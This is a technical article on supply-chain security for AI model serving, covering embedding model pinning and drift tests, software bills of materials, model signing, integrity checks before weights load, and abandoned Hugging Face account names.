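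Cohere's *Announcing Embed Multimodal v4* and Voyage AI's *voyage-4 Embedding Model* describe models with a number in the name. Google also numbers its models, and warns that embeddings from gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 are incompatible. Most of these models also have settings that change the embedding without changing the model's name. For example, according to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, customers can ask for a shorter embedding, which leaves out numbers from the end.

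| Model | What identifies the version | Settings that also change the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small from OpenAI | the name alone | length |
| text-embedding-3-small on Azure | the name and "Version: 1" | length |
| gemini-embedding-2 from Google | a number in the name | length, task prefix, grouping of inputs |
| Embed v4 from Cohere | a number in the name | length |
| voyage-4 on Azure | a number in the name and "Version: 1" | length, number format |

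A provider can also redirect a model's name to a different model. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) reports Google's announcement that requests for gemini-2.5-pro would go to gemini-3.8-flash from December 1, 2026. In May, Google Cloud still listed gemini-2.5-pro as a stable model. Both are chat models, and an application can often cope with differently worded answers. But if a provider redirected an embedding model, new queries would no longer match the stored documents.

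Google Cloud's policy for retired models is safer for search because requests for them typically fail with a 404 ("not found") error, which somebody notices. *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* (2026) reports that a user got this error in February 2026 when requesting two older embedding models through the Gemini API, Google's service for developers.

One of those two models, text-embedding-004, had different end dates on two Google services, so a company should also record which service it uses. Google set the model's shutdown in the Gemini API for January 14, 2026, according to AI Tools History Archive's *Google text-embedding-004*, while Google Cloud listed the same name as available until April 1, 2027.

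### The parts of a pin

A company that runs its own embedding model can fix everything that affects the result. A record for an invented model might look like this:

```
model:          example/manual-search
commit:         4b1f0c2e...   (weights, tokenizer, Python code)
pooling:        mean of all token vectors
normalization:  on
dimensions:     768
longest input:  512 tokens
query prefix:   "query: "
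text prefix:    "passage: "
precision:      float32
software:       lock file of March 3, 2026
```

The commit identifies one exact state of the model repository, whereas the publisher can change what a branch such as "main" contains. The commit covers the weights, the tokenizer and any Python code in the repository. The tokenizer matters because one that splits words differently gives the model different input. If the configuration fetches code from a second repository, as in vLLM's first remote-code flaw, that repository needs its own pinned commit.

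The pooling rule is easy to overlook when pinning an embedding model. Most text models first produce a vector for each token, and the pooling rule combines these into one embedding for the whole text. Suppose a text's three tokens have the vectors (4, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3). One common rule takes the average, which is (2, 2). Another keeps only the first token's vector, (4, 0). The cosine similarity between the two results is 0.71. If a library update changed the default rule, it could alter every embedding while the weight files and their hashes stayed the same.

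Normalization scales each embedding to a length of 1. It doesn't affect cosine similarity, but it does affect the dot product, which many indexes use because it is quicker to calculate. If the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8) loses its last number, the remaining (0.6, 0) has a length of only 0.6. Unless the system normalizes it again, its dot products will be too low compared with those of embeddings that lost less of their length.

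A prefix is short text that indicates what kind of input follows. The model processes it as part of the text, so an application that drops the prefix from its queries gets different embeddings. The pin must also record the maximum input length because some software cuts off longer inputs without an error, and raising the limit would change the embeddings of long documents. Precision is the number of significant digits the computer keeps for each value. float32 keeps about seven, while bfloat16 uses half the memory and keeps between two and three.

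Several of these parts changed between Google's two models, according to its documentation. Given a list of ten texts, gemini-embedding-001 returns ten embeddings, but gemini-embedding-2 may combine them into one. The older model takes the task as a separate setting, while for the newer one developers must write it into the text. The newer model also normalizes shortened embeddings automatically, while customers of the older model have to do this themselves. A developer who re-embedded every document but changed only the model's name in the code could get one embedding for ten texts, or embeddings made without the task.

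The software version is the hardest part to keep fixed. A company that serves its embedding model with vLLM has to install vLLM's security fixes, and an update may bring a new version of PyTorch or different GPU code. Freezing the server to protect the search results would leave its security flaws unpatched. The company should instead update the server and check whether the embeddings have changed.

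### A test with fixed sentences

A company can do this by storing the embeddings of a fixed set of texts and comparing them with new embeddings of the same texts. Suppose the heating company uses text-embedding-3-small to search its manuals. It picks 50 texts that resemble its real ones, including short questions, long passages and part numbers, in every language its customers use. It embeds each text 20 times in separate requests and keeps one embedding of each as a reference. If the texts average 20 tokens, this takes 20,000 tokens and costs $0.0004 at OpenAI's price of $0.02 per million.

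The repeated calls measure normal variation. Most texts should match their reference with a similarity of about 0.999999. If a text behaves like the "War Stories" title, 20 calls have about a 96% chance of revealing both versions of its embedding, and the company can replace that text with a steadier one.

From then on, the company embeds each text once a day and calculates the new embedding's cosine similarity to the reference. It investigates if any similarity falls below 0.9999, which corresponds to an angle of 0.8 degrees between the two embeddings.

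| Event | Typical similarity | Texts below 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary day | 0.999999 | 0 of 50 |
| provider moves a tenth of requests to a different model | 0.999999 | about 5 of 50 |
| pooling changes, as in the example above | 0.71 | about 50 of 50 |
| an unrelated model replaces the old one | 0 ± 0.026 | 50 of 50 |

The second row applies if the company sends each of the 50 texts in a separate request. The probability that at least one reaches the new model is then 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If the company sent all 50 in a single request, the probability would be 10%.

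The stored references are essential, because a test that compared only fresh embeddings with each other would miss a rotation.

If a text falls below the threshold, the company should first repeat the request, then send it from a plain script that doesn't use the company's libraries. If the script's results also differ from the reference, the change is probably on the provider's side. Otherwise, the company should check its own software. It should also run searches with known answers, because the test doesn't measure whether a small change affects how results are ranked.

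For a self-hosted model, the company can run the same test on a spare machine before it installs a security update. If all the texts stay above 0.9999 and the known searches give the same results, it can update the server and keep its index. Otherwise, it has to re-embed its documents as part of the update. If outsiders can reach a serious flaw, the company may need to take the old server off the public internet in the meantime.

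The test has several gaps:

- **Short faults.** A daily run at a random time would have had a 13% chance (193 of 1,440 minutes) of falling within the February incident. Only checks on every response reliably catch something that brief.
- **Rare texts.** If a change affects 1% of texts, a random sample of 50 will miss it 61% of the time.
- **Earlier changes.** The references can't reveal a change that happened between building the index and starting the test, but re-embedding a few documents from the index can.
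- **The application's own steps.** If the test calls the model directly, it won't notice that the search application has dropped a prefix. The company should therefore run the daily test through the application's own code and keep the plain script for diagnosis.

### When the provider withdraws the model

Pinning a hosted model does not keep it available. In April 2026, OpenAI emailed customers a list of models it planned to shut down, which included text-embedding-3-small. OpenAI then sent a correction saying that this was a mistake. Before the correction, a user in *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation* asked OpenAI to publish the model, because switching would mean re-embedding "the entire history". Another user argued in *Deprecation notice* that embedding models should come with a year's notice.

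OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. But in October 2026 it gave users of several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions only three months, and its list of shutdowns included no reason for the shorter notice. In mid-November, that list contained no embedding models. OpenAI's API has an optional shutdown date for each model, which a program can check every day so that customers don't have to rely on email.

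A provider may retire an embedding model while the document collections it indexes are still in use. The models Google Cloud had retired by May 2026 lasted 17 to 23 months, and those it plans to retire in April 2027 will have lasted 28 to 38 months. OpenAI announced that users of its first embedding models would need to move to ada-002 by January 4, 2024, just over a year after ada-002's release.

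The length of the notice matters most for very large collections. If a replacement had the same price and limits as text-embedding-3-small, the heating company could re-embed its 10,000 pages, at 500 tokens each, for ten cents. A billion documents of that length would contain 500 billion tokens and cost $10,000 to re-embed. This would take about 35 days at OpenAI's highest limit for ordinary requests, 10 million tokens a minute. A customer at the lowest paid level, with a tenth of that limit, would need almost a year. Six months' notice would then be too short without a higher limit or another way to process the texts.

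A company that hosts its own model can keep using it as long as it has the files and the licence allows it. The company still has to run the model on maintained software, and a future version of the server may drop support for it. The company would then have to choose between re-embedding its documents and keeping an old server version that no longer gets security fixes.

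## Dependency inventories, tested on these cases

A dependency inventory, or software bill of materials (SBOM), is a machine-readable list of the components in a system and their versions. When someone publishes a flaw, an operator can search the list instead of inspecting every server. An ordinary inventory would have given a timely warning in only one of five cases from the earlier sections, LMDeploy. It would have missed the old FFmpeg inside OpenCV for almost five months, and it could not have revealed the flaw used at NEAR AI or a change in a hosted embedding model.

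### What an inventory contains

In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies set out what an inventory should contain in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. For each component, they ask for a name, version, producer, licence, hash and standard identifier, and for its relationships to other components. Whoever compiles the inventory should mark missing values as unknown instead of leaving them blank.

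Most inventories use one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. A short CycloneDX entry for OpenCV's Python package looks like this:

```
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "opencv-python-headless",
  "version": "4.13.0.92",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/opencv-python-headless@4.13.0.92"
}
```

The last line is a package URL, which combines the package index, name and version into one identifier that a program can look up. FFmpeg does not appear in the entry.

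What ends up in the inventory depends on what the tool reads:

| Source | What the tool finds | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| lock file | every Python package, with its exact version | bundled libraries, the operating system |
| installed packages | the Python packages actually on the machine | bundled libraries |
| container image | Python and operating-system packages | bundled libraries compiled from source |
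| build process | what the build fetched and compiled | anything added afterwards |

A vulnerability scanner then looks up each identifier in a database and compares the version with the affected range. For vLLM's video flaw, it flags 0.13.0 and passes 0.14.1. The scanner needs only the inventory, so a company can check a stored copy against new advisories without accessing the server.

### Entries for models

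CISA argued in 2023 that inventories should also cover AI models and their data, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) recounts. CycloneDX has had a component type for models since version 1.5, also released in 2023. A model's entry can include a model card, which describes the model's task, training data and known limits, and datasets can have their own entries. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, added an AI profile with fields for a model's training, settings and limitations, and a separate profile for datasets.

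This is a CycloneDX entry for the invented embedding model from the previous section, with the hash shortened:

```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "example/manual-search",
  "version": "4b1f0c2e...",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9c41d7..."}],
  "modelCard": {"modelParameters": {"task": "feature-extraction"}},
  "properties": [
    {"name": "pooling", "value": "mean"},
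    {"name": "query-prefix", "value": "query: "}
  ]
}
```

CycloneDX has no dedicated field for the pooling rule or the query prefix, so this entry puts them in free-form properties. A vulnerability scanner would ignore them, but anyone comparing this month's inventory with last month's would see that the pooling rule had changed.

### The five cases

| Case | Would an inventory have flagged it? | Reason |
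|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg in vLLM | only from February 2026 | scanners could match vLLM's version once it had an advisory, but the inventory didn't list FFmpeg |
| Copied pickle code | one project at a time | each copy needed its own CVE |
| LMDeploy, before the first recorded attack | yes, with frequent scans | the advisory named the package and its versions |
| The flaw used at NEAR AI | no | nobody had published a CVE or affected versions |
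| A changed hosted embedding model | no | the name stays the same, and a change isn't a vulnerability |

**FFmpeg.** The decoder flaw was public for 146 days before vLLM's advisory. An inventory that listed FFmpeg 5.1 could have matched the official CVE record, but a scanner that relied on OSV's record of the FFmpeg flaw would have found nothing, because that record names no affected package. OSV's entry for the vLLM flaw lists only vLLM as affected, so a scanner using it would not flag other programs that decode video with the same OpenCV. Once an operator had installed vLLM 0.14.1, a scan for the vLLM flaw would have found nothing even if the new OpenCV package still contained the old decoder.

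**Copied code.** CISA advises authors to record borrowed code as if it were a separate component derived from the original. SGLang's developers could have done this, since their file states that they adapted it from vLLM. A scanner still couldn't have matched vLLM's flaw to SGLang's copy automatically, because vLLM's version numbers don't apply to the copy. But with that record, a person who read about the flaw would have known to check the copy. Searching the source code for the unsafe function would also have worked, without an inventory.

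**LMDeploy.** The attack on the decoy came 751 minutes after the advisory reached GitHub's main index. A company that scanned once a day, at a random time, would have had a 751/1,440 chance, or 52%, of getting the alert before the attack. Hourly scans would have left more than 11 hours to respond. Somebody would still have had to see the alert and install the update in that time, which was mostly evening and night for an operator in Europe.

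**NEAR AI.** The inventory would have listed SGLang, but a scanner had nothing to match it with. The inventory could help after a break-in, when the company has to find every other server running the same software.

**Embeddings.** A company that hosts its own model can detect a change by comparing commits or hashes. A company that uses text-embedding-3-small has no file to hash, and its inventory entry would contain the same name before and after a change, so only testing the embeddings can reveal one. CISA acknowledges that inventories fit cloud services less well because the software changes often, and suggests that customers could request a current list through an API.

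### Why bundled libraries go missing

If the inventory for a vLLM server with a video model didn't list the faulty component, the recipient would have been wrong to conclude that the new flaw didn't affect them. CISA says recipients should be able to draw that conclusion when a component isn't listed.

The announcement of the *SBOMs for Python packages project* uses the term "phantom dependencies" for such components, meaning software inside a Python package that the package's metadata doesn't mention. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found bundled libraries in only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular Python packages. But these libraries affect 28% of the 100,000, because many other packages depend on the ones that bundle them.

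Compiled libraries often get into Python packages through auditwheel, a tool that prepares packages for Linux. It finds the libraries a package needs, copies them in and adjusts the links between the files so that the package works on many versions of Linux.

PEP 770, a Python standard accepted in April 2025, lets package authors declare what they have bundled by putting one or more inventories in an "sboms" folder inside the package's metadata, where scanners can read them. In *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?*, Larson counted over 300 projects that had published such files within months of the standard's acceptance. Even if all 300 were among the 1,878 packages with bundled libraries, that would be only about one in six.

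Adopting these inventories would probably not have been enough for OpenCV. Auditwheel has been able to write them itself since September 2025, but its list covers libraries copied from operating-system packages, according to *SBOM (Software Bill of Materials)*, a guide from the packaging tool Maturin. Alexopoulos and colleagues warn that the list leaves out libraries compiled from source, which can make it look complete when it isn't. FFmpeg is almost always compiled from source. Of the 53 packages they found with a bundled FFmpeg, only two had taken it from a Linux distribution. OpenCV's maintainers compile their own, so they would have to add it to the inventory by hand or with another tool. If they copied the version from their build instructions, the inventory might have listed FFmpeg 8.0.1 for a package that contained 5.1.

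Examining the compiled file avoids this problem. Auditwheel changes a library's header but not its code, so PyXSieve, a tool built by Alexopoulos and colleagues, hashes the unchanged part and looks for the same hash among libraries from Debian, Red Hat and Ubuntu. A match identifies the exact package, including any security fixes the distribution has added. If nothing matches, PyXSieve treats the library as compiled from source and usually gets the version by calling a function in the library that returns it.

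PyXSieve identified 94.9% of the bundled libraries that had at least one known CVE. In a test on 217 files, all the flaws it reported were real. For each of four other tools, at most 32.9% of the reported flaws were real, mainly because the tools ignored the distributions' fixes. The comparison somewhat favours PyXSieve, since the researchers used its hash matching to determine the correct answers for 188 of the files.

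PyXSieve found the JPEG2000 flaw in 17 of the 53 packages with FFmpeg, and in three of those 17 the package's Python code could reach it. The true number may be higher, because the researchers counted FFmpeg 5.1.7 and 7.1.2 as fixed, while Debian lists its packages of both versions as vulnerable.

### How far the tools agree

Inventory tools often disagree about which packages a project contains, although CISA's 2026 guidance states that tools have improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six inventory tools on 3,287 GitHub projects. On average, pairs of tools agreed on 10.09% of the packages in Python projects, 12.77% in Java projects, and 7.84% in C and C++ projects. The two tools that agreed most on Python had 33% of packages in common.

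The tools' results differ partly because the formats allow them to count different things. Results also changed between versions of the same tool. When the researchers repeated the test a year later with newer versions, the average overlap between a tool's old and new results for Python was 47%. A company that compares inventories over time should therefore also pin the version of the inventory tool, or many of the differences will come from changes in the tool.

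Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, so *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared four tools with hand-compiled lists. For Python projects, GitHub's tool found 57.3% of the real components, but only 33.7% of what it listed was correct. It gave the right version for just 21.6% of the components it identified correctly.

A tool that reads only a project's declared dependencies will have trouble getting versions right. Most of vLLM's declared dependencies, for instance, have no exact version, so the tool has to guess the versions or leave the versions out. A scanner can't match a package to known vulnerabilities without a version.

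A lock file largely solves this. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, gave two popular tools, Syft and Trivy, the lock files of projects in four languages. They measured agreement by dividing the number of packages in both inventories by the number in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The result was 1 for every project, and the inventories contained every package in the lock files, including all 1,997 from the Python projects. This shows that the tools can copy a lock file correctly, but not that the inventories were complete, because the researchers checked them against those same lock files, which don't list FFmpeg either.

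The tools could also fail without reporting an error. Both returned an empty inventory for package-lock.json, the usual lock file for JavaScript, although both are advertised as supporting it. A scan of an empty inventory finds no flaws, so a clean result means little unless someone checks how many components the scanner read.

### From a match to a real danger

An accurate inventory can still produce mostly false alarms. Zhou and colleagues checked 113 reported flaws in 16 projects by hand and confirmed only nine. The other 104 were false alarms, usually because the project never used the faulty code. The sample was small and consisted largely of libraries and command-line tools, so the 92% error rate may not apply to a model server that accepts requests from strangers. But Alexopoulos and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a larger scale. Of 3,831 packages that pinned a dependency with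 a vulnerable bundled library, only 312 could reach the faulty function.

Tracing function calls can remove many false alarms, but advisories often don't name the faulty function. Some tools instead use the dependency relationships in the inventory and treat a flaw as harmless if they find no path from the application to the faulty component. Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026), in *No Edges, No Verdict*, examined 78,612 published inventories and found that 52.9% omitted these relationships entirely. In another 8.8%, most components had no recorded connection to anything. So for 61.7% of inventories, a missing path is not evidence that a flaw is harmless. In a small test, a rule that dismissed flaws without a path hid five of 14 that attackers were known to exploit, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a Java logging library.

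A software maker can also use the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a standard way to tell customers which flaws affect its products. A VEX statement names a product and a CVE and gives one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. For "not affected", the maker can add a reason, such as that the program never runs the faulty code. A scanner that reads the statement can then drop the alert.

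Zhou and colleagues object that VEX only transmits a judgement, which somebody at the software maker still has to make. Makers of model servers often can't make it, because the answer depends on the customer. Red Hat, for example, doesn't know which of its customers serve a video model. The heating company could write its own statement that the vLLM video flaw doesn't affect a server that accepts only photographs. That would be correct about the takeover, but it would also hide the leak of memory addresses through error messages, which the same CVE covers.

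### Flaws without a CVE

Matching can find only published flaws. Zhao and colleagues' tests of vLLM and SGLang give some idea of what it misses. They used GRIEF, a fuzzer, which is a program that tries many varied inputs in search of failures. GRIEF replays anything suspicious. Because a model's answers can vary slightly by chance, it also checks whether the original wording was nearly as likely as the new one before it reports a fault.

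The researchers ran it for eight hours on each server. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, though their breakdown by type adds up to 13. Only two had CVEs when the study came out, so a perfect inventory of a vLLM or SGLang server could have flagged at most those two.

At least one of these faults was easy to find. GRIEF took about two minutes to find a combination of valid requests that crashed SGLang.

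An inventory also doesn't record settings. Two LiteLLM gateways can have identical inventories even though one of them accepts the example administrator key.

### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital elements to include a dependency inventory in their technical documentation. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 11, 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. The other main duties, including the inventory, apply from December 11, 2027.

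The law requires the inventory to cover at least top-level dependencies, so a company that sells a product built on vLLM might comply by listing vLLM without Starlette, OpenCV or FFmpeg. Manufacturers also don't have to publish the inventory. Because the law covers products placed on the EU market, it generally wouldn't require the heating company to make an inventory for its own server.

CISA's document calls for an inventory of all components, including transitive ones, while its 2021 predecessor called for only top-level dependencies. The new version creates no requirements, but customers can write its broader scope into their contracts.

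The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on the minimum elements of a software bill of materials for AI on May 12. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the elements include a model's lineage, the origin of its datasets and its security controls, and they supplement an ordinary inventory rather than replace it. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), ANSSI expects the guidance to change as the technology does. Most of the attacks covered here went through ordinary software, so even a complete description of a model's training would not have helped against them.

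### Inventories that nobody reads

A common objection is that companies produce inventories to satisfy a customer or regulator and then file them away, and some evidence supports this. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which 90% of 341 organizations were using inventories or planning to, but that figure doesn't measure daily use. They also found that tools fill in the fields their format requires and often leave out those that governments ask for. More than half of published inventories contain no dependency relationships, and people would presumably have complained about this if many were using them to trace flaws. However, Zięba-Kozarzewski studied files in public code collections, and companies may take more care with those they use internally.

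An unused inventory takes little effort to put to use, and some organizations already do so. Larson reports that Fedora and Red Hat adopted PEP 770 to reduce false alarms from scanners. Alexopoulos and colleagues worked out what was inside Python packages and reported 111 problems, 54 of which the packages' maintainers fixed. Most of these maintainers probably hadn't known which version they were shipping.

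The heating company could set up a useful inventory in perhaps a few days. It would generate the inventory from the container image each time it deploys a server, add the bundled FFmpeg after checking the package file, and record which machine runs which image. A scheduled job would compare the inventory with new advisories every hour and alert a named person. The company could test the inventory by asking that person which machines run SGLang, and at which version. The inventory won't help much against an attacker who needs half a day if the answer takes an afternoon.

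## Integrity checks before weights are loaded

An inventory can record which model files a server should load, but not whether the files on disk are still the right ones. An integrity check compares those files with an earlier record of them, and the server refuses to load the model if they differ. These checks use few resources and detect tampering after a model's release, but they don't help if the publisher released a harmful model.

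### Four kinds of check

Suppose the heating company wants to run a model with 70 billion weights, which takes up about 140 GB. The weakest check compares the names and sizes of the downloaded files with the list on the model's page. It detects an incomplete download, but an attacker can change the numbers in a weight file without changing its size.

A hash reveals any change to a file's contents. The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The chance that an altered file has the same hash is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to produce such a file on purpose. But as with Python packages, a hash from the same site as the file gives little protection against someone who breaks into that site, because they could probably replace both.

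The third check therefore uses a hash from a separate trusted source, such as the company's own record from the day it tested the model. An attacker at the download site can't change that record.

A signature ties the files to their publisher. The publisher signs the files' hashes with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Once the company knows which key or identity belongs to the publisher, it can verify every new version without having to find a trustworthy hash for each one.

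| Event | Names and sizes | Hash from the same site | Hash recorded separately | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The download stops halfway | catches | catches | catches | catches |
| An intruder replaces files on the site | misses | misses | catches | catches |
| A stranger takes over the publisher's old account name | misses | misses | catches | catches |
| The site supplies an older signed version | misses | misses | catches | misses |
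| A thief signs a new version with the publisher's key | misses | misses | catches | misses |
| The model was malicious from the start | misses | misses | misses | misses |

The signature check does worse than the recorded hash in two rows because it accepts anything the publisher has ever signed, while the hash accepts only one version. Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that an attacker who controls the storage could also substitute a different model from the same publisher. The operator can prevent this by specifying the expected model and version as well as the signer. For a model that rarely changes, a recorded hash is simpler and stricter. The signature is most useful when the company first downloads a model or moves to a new version, because it has not yet recorded its own hash.

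### A signed model, step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model repository, including the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. The publisher lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
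3. The publisher signs the whole manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
4. The operator's software verifies the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the files on the disk and compares each hash with the manifest.
5. If anything differs, the server doesn't load the model.

The manifest for an invented model, simplified and with shortened hashes, might contain:

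```
config.json                         sha256:7be1...
chat_template.jinja                 sha256:e8b4...
model-00001-of-00030.safetensors    sha256:c09f...
model-00002-of-00030.safetensors    sha256:2a77...
...
tokenizer.json                      sha256:51da...
```

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the process on a small IBM model. Verification succeeds at first but fails after the user deletes config.json, although the weights are untouched.

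If publishers sign each file separately, an attacker can combine new weights with an old tokenizer and every signature will still be valid. A single signature over the manifest prevents this. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that the manifest lets an operator verify only the files it uses. If a repository offers the same weights in two formats, the operator can skip the one it doesn't use.

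The manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers commonly sign the weights but not the templates and configuration files. An attacker could change the chat template, or point config.json at malicious code, without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole repository closes this gap. OpenSSF's signing tool leaves out only the files that Git uses for its own records by default, according to its documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*.

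The fourth step depends on whose signature the operator accepts. Publishers can sign through Sigstore, an open-source project, without having to guard a long-lived key. The signer logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate for that identity, and a public log records the signature. The operator then has to specify which identity to expect, because software that accepted any valid signature would also accept one from an impostor who signed with their own account. IBM's instructions for its Granite models, for example, specify an IBM email address.

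The fifth step is easy to get wrong. Kliukovkin's proposal to add signature checks to KServe, a platform for serving models on Kubernetes, treats every error as a failure, including a missing signature. If a missing signature were allowed, an attacker who controls the storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature file. The proposal also includes a warn-only mode for the changeover, but Kliukovkin says this mode provides no integrity guarantee.

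Refusing to start lets someone who can damage the stored files keep the service offline. Kliukovkin accepts that trade-off. The heating company could reduce the risk by keeping a second verified copy elsewhere.

### Who signs

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models on Hugging Face. IBM signs Granite models but still calls the feature experimental.

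One of NVIDIA's examples is a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users verify it with NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature proves that NVIDIA published this copy. They still have to trust NVIDIA that it matches what Meta released.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's data science site, automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's identity. This would get far more models signed, since publishers wouldn't have to do anything. But it also makes the site responsible for confirming who the uploader is. An intruder with enough control over the site might be able to sign a malicious model in someone else's name. The public log would record the signature, but that helps only if the real publisher checks the log.

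Nobody appears to have counted how many published models have such signatures. The nearest figure is old and counts signed commits instead, in which a contributor signs a change to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display to tell whether a signature was valid. The share of models that are signed is probably still tiny, since Hugging Face has over three million public model repositories and only a few companies are known to sign theirs.

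### Quantized copies

Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the files the original publisher released. Someone has rounded the weights in that copy, often from 16 bits to about four, so that the model fits on a smaller machine. This changes the weight files, so the original signature no longer applies.

In principle, anyone could check a converted copy of a model by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of GGUF files on Hugging Face. They found the original weights and other source data for up to 148, but none of the 198 recorded the compiler, processor type and settings used for the conversion. Liu and Tsai's standard requires that record, so by their standard nobody could verify any of the repositories.

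These details matter because computers round differently. For example, suppose a processor calculates 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.06, keeping one significant digit. If it rounds after each step, it gets 0.5 and then 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. If it multiplies and adds in a single step, it gets 0.54, which rounds to 0.5. During quantization, such differences can change the scale the program calculates for a whole block of weights. Two honest people can therefore convert the same model and get different hashes, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

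Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. The information on the model pages was enough to reproduce only one. When they also supplied the compiler setting and the precision of each part of the model, seven matched exactly on an ordinary Intel-type processor. So the result of 0 out of 198 reflects missing records more than a technical barrier. Turning off the combined multiply-and-add step made the results agree across the two platforms they tested, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked.

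The person who made the copy could sign it, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest person's signature on a backdoored copy would be just as valid. An operator who needs more assurance can verify the original weights, quantize them in-house and record the hash of the result. This takes time and a machine with enough memory, but the operator no longer has to trust an unknown person's copy.

### What hashing costs

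At 2 GB per second, hashing 140 GB takes 70 seconds. The actual speed depends mostly on how fast the computer can read the file. Kliukovkin timed downloads of 14 and 140 GB on a rented cloud server with a slow disk. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the download time. Hashing the 140 GB afterwards added 53%, because the server had to read everything back from the disk. The first and second rows of this table follow from those measurements, and the last is extrapolated from Sigstore's figure of 1.8 seconds to verify a 14 GB model.

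| Situation | Speed | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pass over a slow cloud disk | 0.12 GB/s | 20 minutes |
| Separate pass, file still in memory | 1.05 GB/s | 2 minutes 13 seconds |
| The example above | 2 GB/s | 70 seconds |
| Sigstore's rate | 7.8 GB/s | 18 seconds |

The heating company should therefore hash the model while downloading it. Hashing several files at once would also help, and the manifest allows this because each file has its own hash.

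*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing models of a terabyte or more on the CPU becomes impractical when done at every stage of development, and proposes using the GPU instead. Hashing a terabyte at 2 GB per second takes 500 seconds, which would be a nuisance for a laboratory that modifies its models constantly but hardly noticeable for a company that loads a model once a month.

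### The gap between check and use

CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading it, because someone may change the files in between. In the Diffusers flaw, the gap between check and use was about 0.3 seconds. The gap can be weeks if a server verifies its files only at download and later restarts from the same disk.

KServe's design makes it easy to overlook that model files can change after they are checked. A separate program downloads the model before the server starts, and Kliukovkin's proposed check would run in that program. If only the server crashes, Kubernetes restarts it without running the program again, so the server would load any changes an attacker had made to the files since the check.

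Operators can narrow the gap by giving the model server read-only access to the files, as Kliukovkin's design does, and by keeping other programs on the machine from writing to them. A check result saved for reuse should refer to the files' hash rather than their address, because the files at an address can change.

Another approach is to hash the bytes as they enter memory. *Sentry* (2025) proposes authenticating models and datasets while they load. The server has to read every byte anyway, so the overhead can be small, and there is no gap between check and use if the server uses the same bytes it hashed. It must not answer requests until the last hash has matched. Loading weights before the check finishes is safe for safetensors files but not for pickled weights, which can run code as they load.

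Some model servers can also replace their weights while running, as SGLang does through a web route. A check at start-up doesn't cover the new weights, so the route needs its own check.

The check also has to run where the model arrives. Many Kubernetes clusters verify a container's signature before starting it, but the server inside may then download a model that the cluster has not verified. Packaging the model as a container image would let the cluster's existing tools verify it, although Kliukovkin found that they need extra configuration.

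### Commit pins and abandoned names

A model's name on Hugging Face consists of the account name followed by the model name. An application that requests a model by name alone gets whatever that name currently refers to.

When someone deletes an account, its name can become available to anyone. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes how researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, exploited this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both platforms offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one abandoned name for each platform and uploaded a model containing harmful code, which they later removed. Both platforms deployed the model, giving the researchers access to the environment where it ran. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for abandoned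 models.

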